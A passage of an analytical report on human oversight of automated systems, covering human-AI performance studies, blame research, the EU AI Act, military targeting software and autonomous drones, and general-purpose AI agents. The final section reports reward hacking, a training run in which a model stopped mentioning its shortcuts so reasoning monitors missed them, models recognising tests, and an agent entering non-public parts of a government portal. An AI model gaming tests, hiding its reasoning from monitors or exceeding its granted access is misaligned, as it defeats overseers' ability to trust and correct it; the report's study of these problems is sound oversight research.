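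*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments that measured how well people, AI systems and the two together performed the same task. It expresses differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much performance normally varies, so that results from different experiments can be compared. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. An organisation that cared only about performance on these tasks would therefore usually have done better to use the stronger of the two by itself.

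The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Two tasks from an experiment by Ángel Cabrera and colleagues illustrate this.

| | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% correct | 55% correct | 69% correct |
| Identifying birds | 73% correct | 81% correct | 90% correct |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI. Participants who could barely tell a real hotel review from a fake one had little basis for overruling the software, and made the results worse when they did. This weakens the usual argument for oversight, since people often adopt software because it outperforms them. In Dane County, by contrast, the judge seems to have outperformed the score, which may be why keeping the judge in charge did no harm.

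Vaccaro and colleagues use a demanding standard, comparing the human-AI combination with whichever of the two performed better alone in each experiment. When the two are close, luck sometimes decides which comes out ahead, which makes the better performer look slightly better than it is. In most of the experiments, people made a complete decision after seeing the AI's complete decision, and only three experiments assigned different parts of the task to each. Combinations did better on tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, than on tasks where they chose among fixed options, as they do in most oversight when they choose whether to approve.

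In October 2026 the same researchers published an update covering 420 newer papers on generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). They had AI agents search for the papers and extract the results, and checked samples of the work themselves. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever did better, by 0.35. The second figure depends on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, since few studies tested the AI alone. Still, its similarity to the earlier result suggests that more capable AI has not removed this shortfall.

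Explanations made no significant difference in the first analysis. In the second, they were associated with larger improvements over people alone, though other features of those experiments could account for this. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, offer a possible reason for such mixed results. They re-examined the 74 papers in the first analysis and found that only ten included feedback, in which participants learned the right answer after each case. When people got explanations without feedback, people and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 better, although the uncertainty range for that estimate includes no benefit.

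No experiment in the set varied feedback at random, so other differences between the studies could explain this pattern. The idea is still plausible, because an explanation gives people a way to recognise a certain kind of mistake, and they learn from feedback which explanations go with mistakes. Judges are badly placed to learn this way because they never find out what the people they detained would have done if released.

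### Legal cover for bad systems

The legal scholar Ben Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policies and concluded that most people cannot do what the policies ask of them. He also argues that if officials and the public believe a person will catch the errors, they are less likely to ask whether an agency should use the algorithm at all. An agency can then adopt an inaccurate or unfair system and avoid responsibility for the harm by pointing to the person who approves each result. Green would instead make agencies show, before they adopt a system, that it suits the decision and that the proposed oversight works.

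The evidence from courts supports the second step better than the first. In Dane County, the judge often overruled the score, and there is no sign that having it made decisions less accurate. But Ben-Michael and colleagues found no evidence that seeing the recommendation made the judge better at telling when to depart from it, so the results do not show that judges reliably correct a score's mistakes. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's approval of COMPAS also fits Green's worry. The court allowed a secret formula partly because a judge would make the final decision, although it had no evidence that judges could tell when the formula was wrong.

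The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in 2019 that after an accident, the person nearest to an automated system, such as its overseer, can become a *moral crumple zone*. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, this person absorbs the blame and so protects the company and its technology, even if they had little control over what happened.

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 shows why this is hard to judge in practice. A test car operated by Uber drove itself into Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, and had cut the safety operators in each car from two to one. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at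 her phone. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and got three years' probation.

Vasquez did deserve some blame, since watching the road was her job. But Uber had asked her to watch a machine that nearly always works and react within seconds when it does not, a task people are known to do badly. Investigators criticised the company for supervising its operators inadequately. Elish's argument is best understood as a claim about how blame gets divided, not that operators are always innocent. A company that chooses a form of oversight likely to fail shares responsibility when that oversight fails.

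### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The EU has postponed these requirements for most Annex III systems until December 2027.

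These provisions avoid some of the mistakes that Green criticises, because they require effective oversight and overseers with real authority. But the experiments suggest that the listed abilities may not be enough. An overseer can know about automation bias and still accept a wrong recommendation on the two-hundredth case of the day. Participants who could see every weight in the apartment model were worse at correcting its mistakes. The power to disregard an output helps only if the overseer can tell which ones to disregard. Article 14 sets no minimum for how many of a system's errors an overseer must catch, and no limit on how many correct results they may overturn.

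An overseer's effect on accuracy depends on both how many mistakes they catch and how many correct decisions they overturn. Suppose software decides 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. Two overseers each correct 60 of the mistakes, leaving 40. The first also overturns 2 percent of the 900 correct decisions, which adds 18 mistakes, for a total of 58. The second overturns 10 percent of them, which adds 90, for a total of 130, more than if nobody had checked. The second overseer intervenes almost twice as often and would look more diligent in a report that counted only interventions.

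For some systems that identify people from their faces, Article 14 also requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border control where the rule is disproportionate under the law. If each person misses 20 percent of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 4 percent. But two people looking at the same pair of similar faces, after the same software has labelled them a match, are likely to make the same mistakes. The true figure could be much closer to 20 percent, and finding it would require a test.

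### What effective oversight would need

Organisations still have reasons to involve people in decisions. A judge can hear that a defendant has just found a job, explain the decision in court and answer for it on appeal. People can also notice that a case is unlike anything in the system's training data. But the experiments suggest that these advantages depend on how an organisation arranges the work.

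Overseers need practice on cases where they learn the right answer afterwards. A general course on AI is a poor substitute, because people with a little knowledge of AI were the most inclined to rely on it too much. Courts could train overseers on old cases in which judges released the defendant, since the outcome is known. This would leave out defendants who were detained, but it would still show trainees which kinds of recommendation tend to be wrong.

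People who supervise automated decisions need enough time, and it may help if they form their own view before seeing the software's answer. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the design made them think first, for example by asking for their own decision before showing the advice. Participants liked these designs less than the others, so a software supplier that only asked users which version they preferred would choose one that made them rely more on wrong advice. An agency under pressure to clear a backlog would probably dislike the more demanding designs too.

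Finally, an organisation can test its overseers while they work. Some airports use software that occasionally inserts an image of a weapon into an X-ray of luggage and records whether the screener notices. This measures how many threats screeners miss and gives them more to find in a job where real weapons are rare. A welfare office could do the same with invented claims that contain a known error, provided that staff removed them before anyone received a payment or a refusal. An agency could also withhold the software's recommendation in a random half of cases, as Dane County did. If decisions are no better with the recommendation, the agency has little reason to keep paying for the software.

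### Whom people blame

Researchers have also asked the public who is responsible when an automated system causes harm. In 2024 Markus Kneer and Markus Christen presented people in the United States, Japan and Germany with Sparrow's case of an autonomous weapon that commits a war crime. Many participants were willing to hold the weapon itself morally responsible. They also partly excused the people involved because those people had used an autonomous system.

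In a 2020 study by Edmond Awad and colleagues, participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian while a person and a machine shared control of it. When only one of them had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the person or the machine. When both had made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less, as one would expect from Elish's argument.

The two findings are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Kneer and Christen compared people who used an autonomous system with people who did not, and those who used one got less blame. Awad and colleagues compared a person with the machine working alongside them, and the person got more of the blame. For example, a driver could get more blame than the car and still get less than someone who caused the same accident in an ordinary car.

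The word "blame" can mean several things. In 2021 Gabriel Lima, Nina Grgić-Hlača and Meeyoung Cha asked people about bail decisions made by humans and by AI. Participants blamed the humans and the AI to a similar degree, but were more likely to say that a human had a duty to prevent future harm. Someone who blames an AI may therefore mean only that it caused the harm, not that it should feel guilty or that punishing it would make sense.

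Surveys like these can help predict the consequences of how people assign blame. If people partly excuse commanders who use autonomous weapons, armies will face less pressure to avoid civilian deaths. If juries tend to overlook a car's faults when the driver was also careless, lawmakers may need to make manufacturers liable by statute. Surveys are also relevant to the claim that our everyday ideas about responsibility can handle new machines, which depends partly on what those ideas are.

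Experiments on how people assign blame do not settle who deserves it. Sparrow argues that a machine cannot be responsible because it cannot suffer punishment, and even if nine out of ten people disagreed with him, that would not show that it can suffer. People's judgments also depend on what they know. Someone who has heard only that Vasquez was looking at her phone may put all the blame on her, then change their mind on learning that Uber had switched off the emergency brake, even though her share of the responsibility has not changed.

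## Reports on targeting systems and autonomous weapons in war

Armies rarely publish evidence like Dane County's on how people use their software. Outsiders rely on anonymous officers, official statements, leaked inquiries and wreckage, and many of the people who provide this information stand to benefit if a particular version of events is believed.

News reports also tend to mix up *targeting systems*, which only recommend targets, with *autonomous weapons*, which select and strike targets without a further human decision.

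### From sensor data to a strike

Soldiers call the steps from finding a target to striking it the *kill chain*. The details differ between armies, but with a targeting system the steps are roughly these:

1. *Collection.* Satellites, drones and phone intercepts supply data. There is no target to refuse yet.
2. *Detection.* Software marks a building, vehicle or person as a possible target. People control this step only in advance, by choosing what the software looks for and how high a score must be.
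3. *Nomination.* An analyst checks the evidence and either puts the target forward or rejects it.
4. *Review.* Officers estimate how many civilians an attack would harm, often with a lawyer's advice. They can refuse it or ask for a smaller weapon or a different hour.
5. *Approval.* A commander authorises the attack or turns it down.
6. *Strike.* A crew fires. Somebody watching live video may still be able to call the attack off.

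With an autonomous weapon, people make the decisions in steps 3 to 5 before launch, about a kind of target in a certain area rather than a particular truck. Unless the weapon keeps a link to an operator, the launch is their last chance to refuse. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy says in Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026) that such weapons can now attack "a target that was not predetermined".

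Many drones in Ukraine are partly autonomous. A human operator picks the target on a screen, and the drone's software tracks it during the last part of the flight, when jamming often cuts the link to the operator.

### Lavender and the Gospel

Most public knowledge of Israel's targeting systems in Gaza comes from Yuval Abraham's reporting for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call. In November 2023 he described the Gospel, which recommends buildings to bomb. The army did not hide this system, and Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, had said that it produced 100 targets a day in the 2021 war, whereas the army used to find about 50 a year in Gaza.

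In April 2024 Abraham described Lavender, which rates people. His sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and whom he did not name. They told him that:

- Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and at its peak listed up to 37,000 people as suspects.
- Officers checked several hundred of the names and judged about 90 percent to be correct. About two weeks into the war, the army let staff adopt the lists without examining the underlying evidence.
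- Officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving an attack, mainly to check that the person was a man.
- For each junior militant, the army at times allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths. Another program reported when a listed man had entered his family's home.

One officer said he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The speed of the checks supports his account. At 20 seconds each, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, while spending an hour on each would take 100 officers 37 ten-hour days. Checking a target's sex would catch the software's mistake only if it had listed a woman, since the armed groups' fighters are men. It would not protect a civilian man with the same name as a fighter.

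If an error rate of 10 percent applied to the whole list, 3,700 people would be wrongly listed. It may not apply, because Abraham's sources also said the length of the list depended on where the army set the threshold. Suppose 20,000 people have high ratings and 10 percent of them are not militants. If the army lowers the threshold and adds 17,000 people, of whom 30 percent are not militants, then 7,100 of the 37,000 people on the list, or 19 percent, are there by mistake. A sample taken before the change would still show 10 percent. The checkers could also compare names only with intelligence the army already had, which might be wrong.

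The army denied much of this. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom soldiers may attack, and said analysts must examine each target independently. Some of the disagreement may be about wording, since a database that combines sources and ranks people could fit both descriptions. But the two accounts of the human check can both be right only if the army's rules required an examination that officers did not carry out.

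Some later reports misattribute statements about Lavender. Gault (2026), in *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War*, writes that the Israeli army told journalists it had not thoroughly vetted Lavender's lists, but anonymous officers said this, and the army disputes it. The officers' account deserves considerable weight because there were six of them, they described their own work, and they had little to gain from admitting that they barely checked. One possible motive to exaggerate is that a person who approved a terrible strike may prefer to believe that a machine chose it.

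The number of civilian deaths also depended on decisions made by people. If officers choose to attack a militant at home at night and accept 15 other deaths, even a version of Lavender that never misidentified anyone would not prevent those deaths.

### American targeting software in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. The American campaign relied on the Maven Smart System, a Palantir program that combines satellite images, surveillance feeds and other intelligence. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, Maven identified the most important targets and helped choose weapons for them. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, runs inside Maven. The Decoder, citing the Washington Post, reports that the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them.

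*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, states that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. This was ten times as many as was possible before Maven. After three weeks the campaign had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to another CSIS estimate reported by Al-Monitor (2026). By 9 April the total had passed 13,000, according to military figures cited by Vision of Humanity.

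Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, said that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot and that AI cut some processes from hours or days to seconds (RTÉ). Critics quoted by Tech Brew think human oversight is becoming a rubber stamp, and Defense One (2026) warns that the push for speed could overwhelm planners' ability to check the data.

The published numbers cannot settle this dispute, because nobody has said how many people reviewed the targets. If 100 officers divided 400 targets a day among themselves and each worked ten hours, they could spend two and a half hours on each target, while ten officers could spend only 15 minutes. The figure for the first day is even less informative, since planners can prepare targets for months before a war begins. The number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are available, so software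 may not account for all of the tenfold increase. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed.

*Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, puts the press reports in context by noting that several armed forces have been bringing AI into their targeting work for nearly a decade. It shares the concern that armies will give up human consideration for speed.

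Time pressure can make a human decision superficial even when nobody breaks a rule. An officer who has a minute for each target cannot open the original images, so he judges the software's summary of them. Refusing also takes more work than approving if he has to give a reason only when he refuses. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output too readily, can add to the danger. Laurent Gisel, who heads the Red Cross's legal team on the conduct of war, told Gault that people trust such systems most when they are tired, stressed and in a hurry, as soldiers usually are.

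### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school and its grounds in the Iranian town of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, and other counts go above 170. Most of the dead were children. The American military has not officially accepted responsibility, but officials told The New York Times that an inquiry had found the United States responsible.

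The Pentagon has not published the inquiry, so the explanations come from leaks, chiefly to Bloomberg. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites Bloomberg's report that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's other findings, which came from officials involved in the review. The officials blamed outdated satellite images, flawed intelligence and staffing cuts as well as too much reliance on AI, the only cause named in the headline. The UN mission saw grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

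In *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, Chennamkulath (2026) describes the basic fault as an intelligence record that nobody had adequately updated after the site changed. If a record still lists a building as military, software that relies on the record will recommend the building as a target, and an officer who checks the recommendation against the same record will approve it. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a person made the final decision in Minab. He may well be right, but that is little reassurance if the person had only the old record to go by. Checking a recent photograph of the site would have been a better safeguard than getting a second approval.

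Armies made such mistakes before they had AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. Planners had located the wrong building, and the databases that should have exposed the mistake still had the embassy at its old address. So even if the Minab inquiry finds that Maven recommended the school, it still has to establish whether analysts working at the old pace would have noticed the children. This is difficult because the effect of the software is hard to separate from that of the staffing cuts.

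The military has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The verification AI could catch a case like Minab if it compared old records with new images and sent every mismatch to an analyst, but it would repeat Maven's mistake if it relied on the same records.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

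Anthropic, whose model was used inside Maven, was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over the limits on military use of the model. In a public statement on 26 February 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, named two uses the company would not permit: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. He wrote that such weapons might prove critical for defence, but that current AI models are not reliable enough to control them. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes" and had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement.

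Hours before the bombing began, the Trump administration banned Anthropic from government systems. The military kept using Claude anyway because, according to the Washington Post's sources, it had become too important to remove (The Decoder). The Pentagon also labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a term normally used for suppliers whose products an enemy could sabotage, and Anthropic sued.

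The two public statements show that the parties disagreed about who sets the limits. They do not show that the Pentagon had asked to put Claude in control of a weapon, and Amodei wrote that the company's contracts had never included either of the two uses. The Pentagon's position has some merit, since voters can remove a government but not a software supplier. But "lawful" is a weak limit here, because no American law or treaty specifically forbids autonomous weapons. A supplier also has good reason to refuse to sell its product for uses in which it knows the product is unreliable.

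Anthropic's limits did not cover Claude's reported use in Iran. A model that ranks targets for an officer's approval is not a fully autonomous weapon, however little time the officer has to decide. The company's limit on such weapons applied to step 6 of the kill chain, while the reports about Minab point to failures in steps 2 to 5.

### Drones that reportedly chose their own targets

Claims that a machine has killed without a human choosing the target go back at least to 2021, when a UN panel reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had pursued retreating fighters in Libya the year before. The panel said the drones could attack without a link to an operator, but it did not establish that they were working autonomously at the time or that they killed anyone.

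In a more specific claim, made public on 10 June 2026, Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that Ukrainian forces had tested ten quadcopters in a "Terminator mode" near Bakhmut around mid-2024. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut. The drones cut their communications, searched an area with their own software and attacked what they found. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that at least two Russian soldiers died.

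Ukraine's government has not confirmed the test, and officially it does not field weapons that select and attack targets without a person. Kokhanovskyy, who said that "everything will be dead" wherever the drones go, works in an industry that sells drones. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports that the deaths were inferred from a later flight over the area by piloted drones. That flight could show bodies, but not what each drone had recognised before it exploded. The claim is plausible, because the technology is cheap and Ukraine has good reason to try it, but it still depends mostly on Kokhanovskyy's account.

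Better evidence exists for the attack of 6 July 2026 on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, which killed a 19-year-old student and two men. The New York Times reported in August that a Russian Molniya drone with an experimental AI system had caused the deaths. Its account relies on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and investigators. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out their reasons:

- The drones that struck the city had cameras but no antennas, and none in the group of about six was transmitting radio signals.
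- Each of the two wrecks that officials showed reporters contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer used in robots that costs a few hundred dollars.
- The module's data were not encrypted. Experts said they had found terrain images for navigation, and code showing what kinds of objects the drone had learned to recognise and attack.

The missing antennas are good evidence that nobody was steering the drone, but they do not prove that it chose its own target, since a cruise missile can also fly to fixed coordinates without an operator. The code is stronger evidence, but only the Ukrainian side is known to have examined it. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were its product, but this does not establish what software was on them. The wreck of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the newspaper's article, so the account of how that drone worked partly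 depends on its similarity to other drones.

The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone missed its target, a detail many summaries leave out. Operators had sent it to a particular petrol station to find propane tanks, but it failed to get around a nearby building and exploded there. Gault's phrase that Russian drones are "deciding which humans to kill" is therefore wrong about this case, because the operators chose the petrol station and the software may have chosen a tank, but neither the operators nor the software chose the victims.

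Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a legal scholar, argues that the operators responsible for these deaths selected a category of target, not a victim. He thinks the law fits such cases badly because it looks for an individual's intention. But Zaporizhzhia is a poor example of a responsibility gap. Someone sent explosives to a petrol station in a city, with instructions to hit gas tanks, and anyone who does that can expect to kill bystanders whether the drone hits or misses. The argument is stronger for a drone sent to destroy tanks in an empty field that flies into a village because of a fault no test had revealed.

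The strike may not have been the first of its kind. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports only that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted with no human in the loop. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* had already concluded that Russia had "likely" fielded another fully autonomous drone, the V2U. It mentions civilian casualties, which could mean injuries rather than deaths. It also cites Ukrainian analysis of captured drones that lacked the parts an operator would need to control them, and reports that V2Us choose targets independently and recognise each other by painted markings. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said that V2Us attacked petrol stations in Kharkiv in May 2026 (Gwara Media, 2026).

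Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said in July 2026 that Ukrainian forces were testing AI systems in Crimea that select targets independently. This admission is more credible than most of the other statements because Ukraine has an interest in publicising Russian attacks and keeping quiet about its own. The remark also fits poorly with Ukraine's official position, so he had little reason to invent it.

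### Checking claims made in wartime

Reports like these can establish that a kind of weapon exists or that a kind of failure has happened, but not how often it happens. Drone makers advertise successes, governments publicise their enemies' crimes, and journalists rightly investigate a bombed school before an uneventful strike on a depot. Nobody can calculate an error rate from reports selected this way, so they cannot settle Heller's claim that machines will obey the law of war better than soldiers do.

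Armies could answer many of the open questions about targeting systems by recording when an officer opened each recommendation, what evidence the officer looked at and what the officer decided. An outside inspector could then establish, for example, that the median approval took 20 seconds, without relying on anonymous witnesses. A low refusal rate would be harder to interpret, because it could mean that officers were careless or that the recommendations were excellent. Inspectors could find out which by planting false targets in a training exercise, much as airports test their luggage screeners.

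An autonomous weapon can leave less evidence than a remotely operated one. Small Wars Journal points out that a drone with no communications link may produce no operator's log or video, so even the army that launched it may not know what it attacked. The drone could store its images on board, but the explosion usually destroys them. The Zaporizhzhia investigators learned as much as they did because some of the drones failed to explode.

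### American policy and the Red Cross's proposals

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. In August 2026 Small Wars Journal described the 2023 version as still in force. The directive requires designers of these weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before use, with exceptions for cases such as defending a ship against incoming missiles.

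The directive does not ban weapons that operate without a human in the loop, though people often read it that way. A commander might exercise "appropriate" judgment by choosing the area, the hour and the kind of target before launch. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Small Wars Journal calls for the Pentagon to state more clearly when weapons may operate without a human in the loop, especially where jamming cuts communications. Otherwise, units under pressure may settle the question by habit before officials in Washington do. The directive also concerns weapons, so it barely addresses software like Maven that only recommends targets.

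The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, has proposed stricter rules since 2021. It would prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapon, those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. It would allow others under limits:

- They may attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks.
- They may operate only for a limited time, in a limited area and on a limited scale.
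- They may operate only where civilians are not present.
- A person must supervise them and be able to step in or switch them off in time.

An interceptor that shoots down missiles over the sea could meet these conditions. The test near Bakhmut would break the ban on targeting people. The attack in Zaporizhzhia would break most of the limits, since propane tanks are civilian objects, people were nearby and nobody could stop the drone. Investigators could check compliance with part of the proposal by examining wreckage, because nobody could have intervened if the drone had no antenna or other communication link.

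Lavender would remain lawful under these rules, because people formally approved each attack. Gisel told Gault that support systems also need limits if they remove people from the kill chain. Those limits are much harder to write down, because a treaty can require a switch, but it is less clear how it could require an officer to think before approving an attack.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

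States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 members decide by consensus. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on an agreement. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting them before the conference that ended on 21 November.

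ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that nations at the UN talks agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. According to Jurist, a group of government experts will draft the text in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons argue that the existing law of war was not designed for automated targeting decisions. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that support binding rules or are open to negotiating them. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons and raised procedural objections. In earlier talks, it said that humanitarian concerns must be balanced against states' defence interests. Critics say both countries also want to remain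 free to develop such weapons.

Russia's legal argument is partly correct. The Red Cross agrees that the law of war, which already forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, applies to every weapon, including future ones. But an officer cannot tell from a general duty to take precautions whether a drone may search for targets for ten minutes or ten hours. Specific rules would make violations easier to recognise, which is one reason to want them and perhaps also to resist them.

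Verification is a more serious difficulty, since autonomy is mostly software. If Kokhanovskyy's account is accurate, the same quadcopter can fly with a pilot and in "Terminator mode" on the same day. Inspectors cannot count autonomous weapons as they count missiles, and Nvidia says it cannot track its modules once resellers have them. Small Wars Journal therefore recommends standards for testing and accountability instead of a total ban, which it expects adversaries to ignore or evade. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants binding rules but finds gaps in the experts' latest draft. Once jamming has cut a drone's link, only what people did before launch can count as control, and the draft places no responsibility on the companies that build the systems.

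Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward", while Stop Killer Robots called it watered down. The outcome depends largely on whether the United States and Russia will accept in 2028 what they refused in 2026, and any single member can again block an agreement. The 98 states could negotiate a treaty elsewhere by majority, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but neither the United States nor Russia joined those treaties.

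## Developers' reports and tests of general-purpose AI agents

Risk scores, hiring models and weapons each do one kind of job, so a court or an army can at least describe what it has delegated, but a general-purpose AI agent has no fixed job. It is a language model (a neural network trained to continue text) with access to tools such as a web browser or an email account. Suppose Tom asks an agent to find him a cheaper electricity supplier and switch his account. The model writes a command to open a comparison site. Ordinary software carries out the command and adds the page to the text the model is continuing, and the model writes the next command. This may go on for hundreds of steps.

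Such an agent has all three properties. It is opaque because its reasons are hard to read. It has machine autonomy because Tom sets the task but approves few of the steps. Approving 300 steps at ten seconds each would take him 50 minutes, and he would probably stop reading them early on. It also has scale, because one company's models serve a very large number of people. CTV News reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had passed one billion active users and two million businesses, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* put the figure at 1.2 billion weekly users in September. These figures include people who only ask questions, so fewer people let a model act for them.

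### Written reasoning and the computation behind it

Most current models write out some reasoning before they act. Tom's agent might write that the cheapest tariff has an exit fee, so it will choose the second cheapest. This reasoning may not solve the problem of opacity, because the model produces it in the same way as any other text. For each word or part of a word, the model passes everything written so far through its layers. These compute long lists of numbers called *activations*, and the last layer determines what is likely to come next.

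The written reasoning affects what follows, because the model takes its own text as input. But the activations can carry information that never appears in the text. The agent might favour a supplier because the supplier's name was common in the training data, yet write only about the exit fee. The activations are opaque in Burrell's third sense, a mismatch between how a model works and how people reason. The written reasoning is easy to read, but it may be an incomplete or wrong account of why the agent made its choice.

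Training can make a model's written reasoning a less complete account of what it does. Developers reward a model for completing tasks, and it may learn to get the reward by taking a shortcut, which researchers call *reward hacking*. For example, a model that has to make a program pass its tests may write code that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention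 rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

Anyone who monitored this model by searching its reasoning for suspicious words would have thought it was improving. If the shortcuts increased as much as the signs of them did, shortcuts it did not mention became about four times as common. The run was small and was not part of any released model. But in a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

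### Reading a model's activations

A model's activations might contain information that its written reasoning leaves out. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on finding such information. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. The team used to seek a full account of how a neural network works, but this proved difficult, and it now prefers work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's researchers announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025.

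One of the more successful methods translates activations into English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two copies of the model under study:

1. The first copy receives a list of activations and writes a description of it.
2. The second copy receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the original numbers.
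3. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close, so the description has to carry information about the activations.

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used this method to find cases where the model treated a situation as a test without saying so. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would mislead its examiners. However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions, so a description may contain errors that do not hurt the reconstruction. Rudin's objection to post hoc explanations therefore applies here too. Because of the possible errors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main findings by other methods.

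Anthropic already uses monitors based on such translations, but Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. Cammarata is more hopeful about a full account. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most individual neurons even in models with trillions of weights. Even if he is right, Tom would still need to know how those neurons together led his agent to choose one supplier.

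### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered non-public parts of an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent was working on a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files.

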